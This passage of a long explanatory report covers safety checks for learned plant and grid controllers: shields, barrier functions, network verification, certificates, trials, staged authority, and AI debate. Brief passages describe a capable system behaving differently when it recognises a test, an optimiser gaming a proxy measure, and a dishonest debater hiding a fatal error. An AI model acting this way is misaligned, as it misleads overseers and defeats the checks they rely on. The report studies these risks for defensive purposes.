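*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes a similar combination of main controller, monitor and backup controller, with a single certificate covering all three. The monitor can also check for signs that the engineers' assumptions have failed. For example, if the water warms by 0.4°F in a minute, the 43.8°F threshold is no longer safe, and the simple controller should take over early.

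### Shields that replace one action

Simplex hands over control of the whole plant, which may lose the advanced controller's savings for hours, whereas a shield changes only the unsafe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres a second flow in when the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change to limit wear.

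Software builds the shield before the controller starts work:

1. Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the level is always above zero" or "if the valve closes, it stays closed for two more seconds".
2. They supply a rough model of the tank, which gives only the ranges of the flows.
3. The software treats control as a game in which the tank always behaves in the worst way the model allows. It finds every state from which the controller can avoid breaking a rule forever.
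4. While the plant runs, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nobody is using hot water. From 93 litres the level can reach 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100. The shield also prevents the valve from closing when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again. An operator may not see why the shield keeps the valve closed with 6 litres to spare, but can confirm the reason with simple arithmetic.

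Engineers can place the shield before the controller, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. A shield placed after the controller works with a policy that has already been trained. It has to stay in place because the policy may keep choosing unsafe actions that the shield has always corrected.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on simulated robots, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. The car never crashed when it had a shield, but was still crashing at the end of its training when it didn't. The tank controllers found the best policy with or without a shield, though the shielded ones found it sooner. Shielded controllers did at least as well as unshielded ones in these small problems.

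The guarantee depends on the model in step 2. If the tank cracks and loses 3 litres a second, the level can fall from 4 litres to zero before the valve may open again. The method counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work where the model is right. Engineers can widen the model's ranges to cover more possible behaviour, but the shield then blocks more actions.

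### Barrier functions

The tank's shield works with a finite list of states, 602 in this case. For quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature, engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a formula h that is positive when the plant is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. At each step, the filter requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that engineers choose. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor used in training.) The condition lets the plant use up only a fraction γ of its remaining margin in one step. If h starts at zero or above, it can therefore never become negative.

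If the water temperature T must not exceed 45°F, then h = 45 − T. When T is 43 and γ is 0.5, h is 2 and must be at least 1 after the next step, so the temperature may rise to 44 at most. If the controller requests a setting that would heat the water to 44.6°F, the filter substitutes the closest setting that keeps it at 44. The next two steps allow 44.5 and then 44.75, so the water can approach 45 but not pass it. With γ = 1, the filter would allow 45 immediately. With γ = 0.1, it would allow only 43.2, which leaves more time to respond to a surprise but slows the controller down.

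The filter also needs at least one permitted action at every step. If a chiller fails and the water will warm by 3 degrees whatever the controller does, no setting satisfies the condition. Engineers have to show that this cannot happen in the situations they plan for, much as the water tank's software did by planning ahead.

If the temperature sensor reads 2°F low, it shows 43 when the water is already at 45. The filter correctly calculates h = 2 from that reading and permits a reading of 44, which means a true temperature of 46, over the limit. In a few more steps the water could reach almost 47, which may have happened in the BCOOLER trials if the master sensor was the faulty one.

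Filters can also limit the effect of a language model that chooses setpoints for a faster controller. Du and Chan treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance. If the faster controller changes a valve by at most 2% for each degree of error in the setpoint, and the setpoint is never wrong by more than 3 degrees, the valve is never off by more than 6%. Engineers can then study whether the plant stays stable under a disturbance of that size. A filter that accepts only setpoints between 42 and 45°F keeps the error within 3 degrees, as long as the right setpoint is also in that range. Du and Chan call their general version of this argument a design template, not a theorem. They find that more capable models often have weaker formal assurances, and that the widespread lack of stability proofs is the field's central open problem.

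### Proving what a network will do

A filter checks each action when the controller proposes it. Engineers can also sometimes prove beforehand that a neural network will never produce certain outputs, which testing cannot prove for a network with continuous inputs.

Consider a tiny network that takes a reading x between 0 and 10 and raises a setpoint by max(0, x − 3) − max(0, x − 5) degrees. Each "max" is a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero until its input becomes positive. To prove that the network never raises the setpoint by more than 2 degrees, a program can consider three cases:

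- If x is below 3, both units output zero, so the setpoint does not change.
- If x is between 3 and 5, the increase is x − 3, which is at most 2.
- If x is above 5, the increase is (x − 3) − (x − 5), which is exactly 2.

These cases cover every possible reading, including ones nobody would think to test. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰.

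In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford introduced Reluplex, a program that avoids most of this work by splitting a unit into cases only when the proof requires it. (The name comes from the simplex algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, not from the Simplex design.) They applied it to experimental networks for ACAS Xu, which advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. The system used 45 networks of 300 units each. Each network used the positions and speeds of the two aircraft to score five pieces of advice: a strong or weak turn to either side, or "clear of conflict".

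Reluplex proved that the networks it checked would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. When checking another property, it found an input for which one network gave advice that the network's designers had ruled out. Engineers could learn both results without understanding how the networks computed their scores.

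These proofs cover the system's advice but do not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a model of the world, engineers can only verify how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, they would also need a model of how both aircraft move and how pilots respond. Similarly, a proof that a cooling plant's controller never requests a setpoint above 45°F does not establish what the water temperature will be when a pump fails.

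### Certificates that are hard to find and easier to check

Engineers can prove that the plant itself stays within a limit by finding a quantity that always shrinks. Suppose x is the difference between the water temperature and its setpoint, in degrees, and y is how far a valve is from its normal position. At each step, x becomes 0.5x + y, and y becomes 0.5y. Both eventually approach zero, but x can grow at first. If x is 0 and y is 1, x is 1 after one step. An engineer wants to show that the temperature will always stay within 4 degrees of its setpoint.

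The quantity V = |x| + 4|y| provides the proof, because after one step

new V ≤ 0.5|x| + |y| + 4 × 0.5|y| = 0.5|x| + 3|y| ≤ 0.75 V.

V falls by at least a quarter at every step, so if it starts at 4 or less, it stays at 4 or less. Since |x| is never larger than V, |x| also stays at 4 or less. Someone had to find the 4 in the formula for V, because the simpler |x| + |y| can grow from one step to the next. With that formula, anyone can check the proof in one line.

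The classic example of a certificate is a Lyapunov function, V, which should shrink as the plant runs. Writing V by hand may be hopeless when a neural network controls the plant, so researchers train a second network to act as V. A checking program then searches for a state where V does not shrink, and any state it finds becomes a training example for the next attempt. Ammann expects AI systems to do the hard work of searching while the checker stays small and trusted. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, so people need to understand those lines but not the controller or the proof.

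This is a practical version of Christiano's suggestion to reject plans that are hard to check. The checker can be less capable than the controller, and a persuasive explanation cannot influence it. But when V is a neural network, showing that it shrinks in every state requires the same kind of case-by-case proof that Reluplex performs, which can be too slow for large networks.

### A shielded agent on a simulated power grid

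In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield on the kind of simulated grid used in RTE's competitions. A learned policy proposes an action, either disconnecting one line or doing nothing. The shield simulates one step ahead and blocks the action if it would load any line beyond its limit. Malik trained the policy on a small grid and later used it on a large one without retraining.

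In the stress tests, Malik disconnected a line and averaged the results over 20 runs of up to 200 steps each. A peak loading of 1 means the most heavily loaded line just reached its limit. "Flat" policies choose grid actions directly, while in "hierarchical" policies a high-level policy proposes changes to the layout and a lower layer carries them out.

| | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Actions blocked per run |
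|---|---|---|---|
| **Small grid, line outage** | | | |
| Flat policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Flat policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| **Large grid** | | | |
| Flat policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shield with random actions | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchical policy | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

With the shield added, the flat policy survived three times as long after an outage. But the average peak was still 14% above the limit the shield was supposed to enforce, even though the shield made its predictions with a model of the same grid it was protecting. A line outage can overload other lines before the controller acts. The shield may also replace a blocked action with no action, which does not relieve an existing overload. Because it predicts only one step ahead, it can permit an action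 that leaves no safe choice two steps later. The water tank's shield avoids this problem by planning ahead, which is far harder on a grid with many lines. Malik lists prediction over several steps as future work.

The hierarchical policy with a shield did best after an outage, but the shield blocked only one action in every four runs. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the policy, though we can't confirm this because Malik did not report how the hierarchical policy handled outages without a shield. On the large grid, the flat policy without any shield did about as well as the full design.

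The paper is also visibly a draft. It gives the shield's threshold as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another, describes two different ways of replacing a blocked action, and still contains a note about inserting the figures. Its results suggest that a shield can help a weak policy survive, but they don't support its claim that the shield guarantees safety whatever the policy does.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" programme

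Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend these methods from single limits to AI systems in general. They propose three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure about.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

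"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from level 0, no model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. BCOOLER's ten prediction networks would fit level 1, a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, experts have fully audited the model's causes and effects. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom and strong guarantees only at levels 8 to 10.

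The world model can allow a range of behaviour instead of predicting everything exactly, provided the proof holds for the whole range. The water tank's model, for example, allowed any outflow between 0 and 1 litre a second. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way too, because an accurate model of human behaviour would be too complicated to inspect.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the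 near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the programme, treats these two as the most substantial written or recorded criticisms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) puts guaranteed safety by design on its research agenda but describes reliable world models as difficult to build.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a cooling controller makes 288 decisions a day and ε is one in a thousand. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is then 75% for one day and 13% for a week. To guarantee 99% for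 a year, ε would have to be about one in ten million. Most model errors would do no harm, so the plant would probably do much better than these figures, but the proof does not guarantee that.

The critics' objection is less serious for a water tank than for a general-purpose AI system. Engineers can measure how fast a tank fills, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers already routinely write safety specifications when they design automatic controllers. The objection is more serious for the harms that are hardest to notice in a plant, such as slow corrosion, because if the model leaves them out, a valid proof can still conclude that the plant is safe.

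The main public attempt to apply these ideas has moved away from physical plants. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme in 2024, partly to show AI systems working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple directed it until Ammann took over. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so the agency dropped its plan to develop specialised ones and expanded its work on verification tools. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The first-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to continue to their scheduled end.

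ARIA made this change because, according to Dalrymple, software gives faster feedback and AI has made cyberattacks more urgent. No failure of guarantees in physical plants prompted it. Verified software also has a better record. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. She still lists energy dispatch and industrial process control as possible later uses. But she acknowledges that it may not be feasible to find a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, which is why she is interested in learned certificates. ARIA's programme ends in 2027.

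### Harm that stays within the limits

A filter cannot enforce a constraint that nobody has written down, and the managers at the BCOOLER sites could not list all of theirs. Missing constraints can matter more when the controller is capable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks safety well in normal use may no longer track it once a strong optimiser works against it, as in the earlier example of the thermometer beside an air vent.

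Steps that are each permitted can also add up to harm. The tank's rule against wear requires three seconds between changes of the valve, but a controller could obey it and still move the valve 28,800 times a day. To prevent this, the shield can count the changes and block any beyond, say, 50 a day. The heat and power units at Darmstadt could have had a similar limit on starts. This method works for any damage that someone knows how to count, but not for a crack that grows for reasons nobody has identified.

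A better controller may also leave less room for error. Suppose the water temperature limit is 45°F, but operators have always kept the water at 42 out of habit. If a sensor reads 2 degrees low, the water is actually at 44, which is still within the limit. A learned controller then saves energy by letting the water warm until the reading is just below 45, so the same sensor error puts the water at almost 47. The filter works as well as before, but the plant has lost the undocumented margin that the operators' habit provided.

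People can restore the margin by changing the limit, which is more manageable than judging 288 decisions a day. Ammann expects that as verification spreads, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Operators can help with this because they know, for example, which sensors drift and which pumps are old.

However, wider margins cost money. If engineers think the sensor could be wrong by 2 degrees in either direction, they have to keep its reading at or below 43°F. If each degree of warmer water saves 2% of the chillers' energy, the margin increases their energy use by about 4%, which is noticeable compared with BCOOLER's total savings of 9% and 13%. The filter would cause this extra energy use even when the sensor was accurate. A more accurate thermometer would let the engineers safely avoid most of it.

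## Judging a controller by its results: trials, shadow running and staged authority

A safety filter can keep chilled water below 45°F, but the plant's owner also needs to know whether the controller saves energy and whether it harms anything the filter sets no limit on. Engineers usually begin with methods that cannot harm the plant, because the controller does not yet run it. These methods are good at finding obvious faults but provide little evidence about the unfamiliar actions that puzzle operators most.

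### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new controller receives live sensor readings and proposes actions while the old controller still runs the plant. Engineers can find out at almost no risk whether the new controller freezes when a sensor fails or requests a forbidden setting. Yokogawa tested its controller on live data at Yokkaichi before operators began using its advice.

Shadow running doesn't show what a controller's proposals would have done, because nobody carries them out. A plan with several steps may not get past the first one. Google's cooling controller, for example, turned down a chiller before it sped up the fans. In shadow running the chiller would have stayed at full power, so the log might have contained the same puzzling proposal every five minutes and never the change in fan speed that explained it.

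*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (Gassert and Althoff, 2024) uses shadow running to train a controller as well as to test it. The old controller supplies examples of reasonable actions and steers the process towards good states. The software hands control to the learned controller only in states where it estimates that the learned controller would earn more reward than the old one. This limits the damage during training, but the handover depends on an estimate of how well untried actions would work.

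### Estimates from past data

Engineers can also use the old controller's records to estimate how a new one would have performed, which is called off-policy evaluation. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to occasions when the old controller happened to do what the new one would do. For n separate decisions, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leads to the estimate

(1/n) × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ), where w = π(a|s) / π_b(a|s).

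Here r is the result of a decision, π(a|s) is the probability that the new controller takes action a in state s, and π_b(a|s) is the probability that the old one does.

Suppose that on dry days the old controller set the condenser water to 24°C nine times out of ten and to 21°C otherwise, while the new one always chooses 21°C. Out of 1,000 records, about 100 count, each with a weight of 10. If the old controller chose 21°C only once in 1,000 times, a single record gets a weight of 1,000, and the estimate depends on that record, which may be unusual. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) warns that the variance increases dramatically in such cases. If the old controller never chose 21°C, there are no records to weight, and the formula divides by zero.

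The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. If the old controller had a 90% chance of making each choice the new one would make, it had about a 1 in 15 trillion chance of matching all 288 decisions in a day.

Records from plants that run on fixed rules are especially hard to use, because the same state always produces the same action. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats such records, and entirely new actions, as harder problems than rare actions. Engineers can discard records that have extreme weights, but *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this usually changes what is being estimated, and that the data contain no information about the results of actions nobody took.

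Another approach is to calculate a range instead of a single estimate. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) does this by assuming that an action has similar results in similar situations. Suppose the old controller used a setting of 21°C only when it was 10°C or colder outside, and the setting saved $3 an hour at 10°C. If the saving can change by at most $1 for each degree outside, it must be between $1 and $5 at 12°C. At 20°C, the range runs from a loss of $7 to a saving of $13. If the old controller never used a setting in any weather, there is no known result from which to calculate a range. Many of the decisions that operators cannot judge involve actions the old controller never took.

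### Simulators and digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation designed to predict how a particular real process will respond to different actions. Engineers can use it to try actions that are missing from the records, if it predicts their effects correctly. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) defines a twin as correct if, for every starting state and sequence of actions, it produces each possible outcome as often as the real process would.

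Cornish and colleagues explain that, without strong assumptions, past data cannot prove that a twin meets this standard. Suppose operators start a second chiller whenever they see a crowd arriving, and no sensor records the crowd. In the records, the water is warmer when a second chiller is running. A twin fitted to these records could predict ordinary days very well and still wrongly predict that starting a chiller warms the water.

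Past data can still prove some twins wrong. Suppose operators ran two chillers on 60% of days, and the water exceeded its limit on 10% of those days. If they had run two chillers every day, the water would have exceeded the limit on between 6% and 46% of days, because it could have done so on none or all of the other 40%. A twin that predicts 60% is therefore wrong, while one that predicts 20% passes the test but may still be wrong. If nobody ever ran three chillers, the range for three is 0% to 100%, so the data can't rule out any prediction. Cornish and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this test to a simulator of human physiology, using the records of intensive-care patients.

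Over two days, the electricity and gas totals from the simulator behind the Darmstadt heating policy differed from the measured totals by 6% and 5%, according to Lademann and colleagues. However, several of the values that the engineers had adjusted to achieve this match ended up at the edge of their allowed range, which suggested an error in the model or the measurements. Matching the totals under familiar operation is also weak evidence that the simulator can predict the effect of constantly charging and discharging a tank.

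A controller tested in simulation can go on to perform well in a real building. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a learned controller that used 29% more energy in simulation than an ideal model-based one. Over two months in a real building, it held the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. In one survey they cite, only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings included a test in a real building.

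Even with a perfect simulator, a limited number of runs leaves some doubt about how reliable a controller is. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) finds that raw success rates can make people overconfident, especially when a controller is close to the required standard. Suppose a controller must succeed at least 90% of the time and succeeds in 19 of 20 simulated runs. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that it meets the standard is only about 64%.

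Engineers can make a simulation more realistic by connecting real equipment to it. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes how researchers connected a voltage controller to commercial inverters while a computer simulated the rest of the grid. This let them test what happened when messages arrived late, a problem that pure simulation can miss.

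### Trials in which controllers take turns

The best way to measure average performance is a switchback experiment, in which the two controllers take turns running the plant. The DeepMind–Trane trials used this design, swapping controllers daily and excluding the first two hours after each swap.

Researchers ignore those hours because one controller's effects carry over into the other's turn. If the new controller cools a storage tank overnight and the old one takes over at 6 a.m., the old one spends the morning using water that the new one used energy to cool. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that if researchers compare averages over an entire trial of length T, the error cannot shrink faster than 1/∛T, so cutting it to a tenth takes a trial at least 1,000 times as long. If they discard a suitable period after each switch, the error shrinks roughly as √(log T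 / T), and the same improvement takes a trial a little over 100 times as long.

Switching frequently between controllers exposes both to similar weather and demand, but leaves less time for the previous controller's effects to fade. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives an example in which effects last two hours and the best design chooses a controller at random about every two hours. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) finds that when these carryover effects are large, frequent switching causes much more bias than alternating whole days. A heavy building that takes days to warm up may need week-long turns, and only about a dozen of those fit in a summer.

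Sandia National Laboratories tested its voltage controller for one day at a site in Texas and compared the result with a day without it. Voltage there usually runs about 5% too high, and the controller brought it closer to the target. The difference was visible on a graph, but sunshine and demand can also differ between two days, so estimating the average improvement would require many more days of testing.

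### What a year without failures proves

A good trial can measure average savings within months, but it is much worse at ruling out rare failures. If each decision fails independently with probability p, the chance of n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n decisions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

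A controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. After a year without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 per 100,000 decisions, or roughly three failures a year. To rule out more than one failure a year, the plant needs three years without a failure, and to rule out more than one a decade, it needs 30. Making decisions every minute would not shorten these periods, because the controller would have five times as many successes but also five times as many chances to fail.

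The same calculation applies to shorter trials. In December 2025, software from Emerald AI managed the power use of 96 processors in a London data centre for five days. It met every one of more than 200 simulated requests from the grid, according to Transport and Energy's *AI infrastructure demonstration aims to prove flexibility* (2026). Two hundred successes without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.5% per request, which would mean about three failures in the next 200.

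*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives 4.6/n as the limit for 99% confidence. Aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level.

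A controller's decisions are also rarely independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that failures can cluster because a system enters a difficult situation and stays there, or because one failure corrupts its internal state. Suppose all 288 decisions in a day succeed or fail together. A year without failures then gives only 365 independent results, and three bad days a year remain possible. That would mean 864 bad decisions a year, compared with three if the decisions were independent.

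Salako and Zhao also find that a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. A long run of successes might mean that the controller is reliable, or that its failures come in long clusters and the first cluster has not begun. A few isolated failures would make clustering less likely.

### Widening authority in steps

A trial cannot rule out rare failures, but engineers can limit the damage an early one does by giving the controller authority in stages. They might move it from shadow running to advice, then to direct control within a narrow range, and then to a wider range. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) provides a way to decide how quickly to proceed, by calculating a "confidence horizon", which is how much longer a system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted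 level.

In a simple version, suppose engineers are 90% confident beforehand that a controller will never cause a serious failure. If it might, they assume only that it has the same unknown chance p of failing each day. After n days without a failure, the probability of another m such days is at least the smallest value that

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

can take for any p. When m is three times n, this is about 95%. At an accepted risk of 5%, one good month therefore justifies three more, and those four months justify another twelve. Running three plants for one month uses up the same allowance as running one plant for three, and a heat wave could affect all three at once.

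The result depends heavily on the engineers' initial 90% confidence. If they start out only 50% confident, the guaranteed probability for the next three months drops from 95% to about 70%. This initial confidence has to come from something other than the trial, such as proofs, safety filters or experience with similar controllers.

Each widening of authority also changes the conditions in which the controller operates. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to conditions expected to be slightly easier. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new conditions, confidence that the vehicle is reliable enough is 84%. Adding 1,000 scenarios without a failure from the old conditions raises it only to about 90%, and further old evidence adds little.

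Retraining raises a similar problem, because the existing evidence comes from the previous version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence over to a new version if engineers can justify assuming that it is an improvement. For a controller like BCOOLER, whose networks changed daily, they would have to justify that assumption for each day's version.

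### Failures that a trial can miss

The 3/n rule assumes that future conditions will match those in the trial. A once-in-20-years heat wave has only a 5% chance of occurring during a one-year trial. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical, not just similar. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that never appears in its operating records. If a new plant occasionally sends the combination of inputs that activates this mode, the software will fail there despite its perfect history. In another case, developers were sure their program did not depend on GPS, but it soon malfunctioned when assessors switched on a jammer. Engineers can deliberately create some unusual conditions, but only those they think of.

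The rule also assumes that people notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and for how long. Wear is easy to miss without close checks over a long period. In the Darmstadt factory, the heat and power units ran for an average of 10.8 hours at a time under the learned policy and 11.2 under the rules, a much smaller difference than in simulation. But the trial lasted three days, enough for only about six such runs, so it could not establish how many starts the policy would cause in a year. Even after a year, a bearing that will last four years instead of ten would look fine.

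Engineers can look for earlier signs, such as vibration or the number of starts. Bishop and colleagues distinguish such "leading indicators" from "lagging" ones like accidents. An early sign is useful only if it predicts the damage, and to know that, someone must again understand how the equipment fails.

A controller might also behave differently during a test, even without any intention to deceive. A simulator may lack the noise of real sensors, or staff may clean the equipment before a trial, and a learned policy can respond to such differences. A more capable system might recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour as a result. Good behaviour in a recognisable test is therefore weak evidence of how the controller will behave in ordinary operation. Engineers can reduce the risk of being misled by making tests resemble ordinary operation and by continuing to measure results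 afterwards.

### Test facilities for the power grid

A physical test grid lets researchers cause faults without cutting off customers, and may reveal effects that a simulator omits. Idaho National Laboratory has one that can operate at up to 138 kilovolts. In 2025 it launched Testing for AI Grid Resilience, a voluntary programme to test AI for grid operation (Huffman 2025, *TAIGR*). Suppliers at the programme's first workshop acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks. The laboratory and its partners then started a project, AMARANTH, to investigate AI safety and resilience.

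Huffman reports plans for testing but no results for any AI system. Idaho National Laboratory's other work includes a white paper by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, on the uses and consequences of AI for utilities. According to its *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, the laboratory has also classified grid products by how much they include AI and developed Cognito, a framework that helps utilities assess their readiness. This work can help a utility decide where to use AI, but it does not measure how well a particular controller performs.

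One of the laboratory's strategists told Huffman that AI can make mistakes by "recommending actions that human experts would know not to take". Tests built around such mistakes would not cover the harder case, in which experts cannot tell whether the recommended action is a mistake.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Mjölnir testbed is narrower and measures how easily someone could make a model behave unsafely or reveal private data. Users upload a model and run simulated attacks on it, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). This lets users compare models directly, but a model that resists attack can still make poor decisions in normal operation. Of these American laboratories, Sandia has reported the most direct evidence about a working controller, but its published comparison covers only two days.

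### Which harms still need a check beforehand

Results are a good basis for judging harms that are frequent, measurable and reversible. Others need a check before the action takes effect, or a different kind of measurement:

| Harm | What results reveal | What else the plant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted energy, uncomfortable rooms | The average effect, within weeks or months | Little beyond ordinary limits |
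| Gradual wear | The damage, often after the trial has ended | Inspections, and limits on starts and sudden changes |
| A rare overload or explosion | The failure, once it has happened | A safety filter and a backup controller |
| Failure in unfamiliar conditions | Nothing until those conditions arise | A way to detect them and return to simpler rules |
| Harm that no sensor records | Nothing, however long the trial | New measurements, or someone who knows what is missing |

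The hardest case is a severe, irreversible harm that no written limit covers. Results would come too late to prevent it, so someone would have to recognise the danger in that particular decision before the controller acts on it.

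## Debate and other scalable oversight methods: theory and tests

Debate is based on the idea that an operator who cannot recognise a dangerous decision alone might recognise it once a second AI system points out the danger. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. In theory, a weak judge can settle extremely hard questions this way. In experiments, debate has helped some judges, made no difference to others and misled a few.

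### How a debate narrows the question

The basic game has four rules:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information.
4. One system's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge only has to settle the point about passports, without comparing everything that matters about the two places. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali, she would have used it, so a single line of argument between strong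 opponents is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments. The rules help the honest side because both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and because refuting one of an opponent's points is enough to win. People can also choose to use debate just for training, then let the system answer without an opponent.

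### What the theory proves

Computer scientists distinguish problems that a modest computer can solve from those where it can only check a proposed solution. Irving and colleagues prove that debate lets such a computer judge answers to a much larger class of problems, called PSPACE. A computer can solve these with a reasonable amount of memory, though it might need an extremely long time.

Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims 78,499:

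1. Alice has to state how many primes lie in each half of the range. The true numbers are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers is wrong.
2. Bob names the half with the wrong number, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.
3. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The judge does some addition and tests one number instead of a million. But the proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and list reasons it might fail with people, who may keep believing what they already believe.

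They also ran a small test in which a program acted as judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters could see the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and each revealed three pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with debate. Part of that gain came from choosing between two named digits instead of ten. When the debater arguing for a wrong digit did not have to name it in advance, the judge was right 74.4% of the time.

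### Arguments with an error nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges, mainly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no solution to this problem, which they called obfuscated arguments.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob's computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a practical time. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob knows this but doesn't know which one, so he has a one in ten chance of challenging the false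 claim. If Alice splits that range into ten again, his chance of guessing right both times is one in a hundred.

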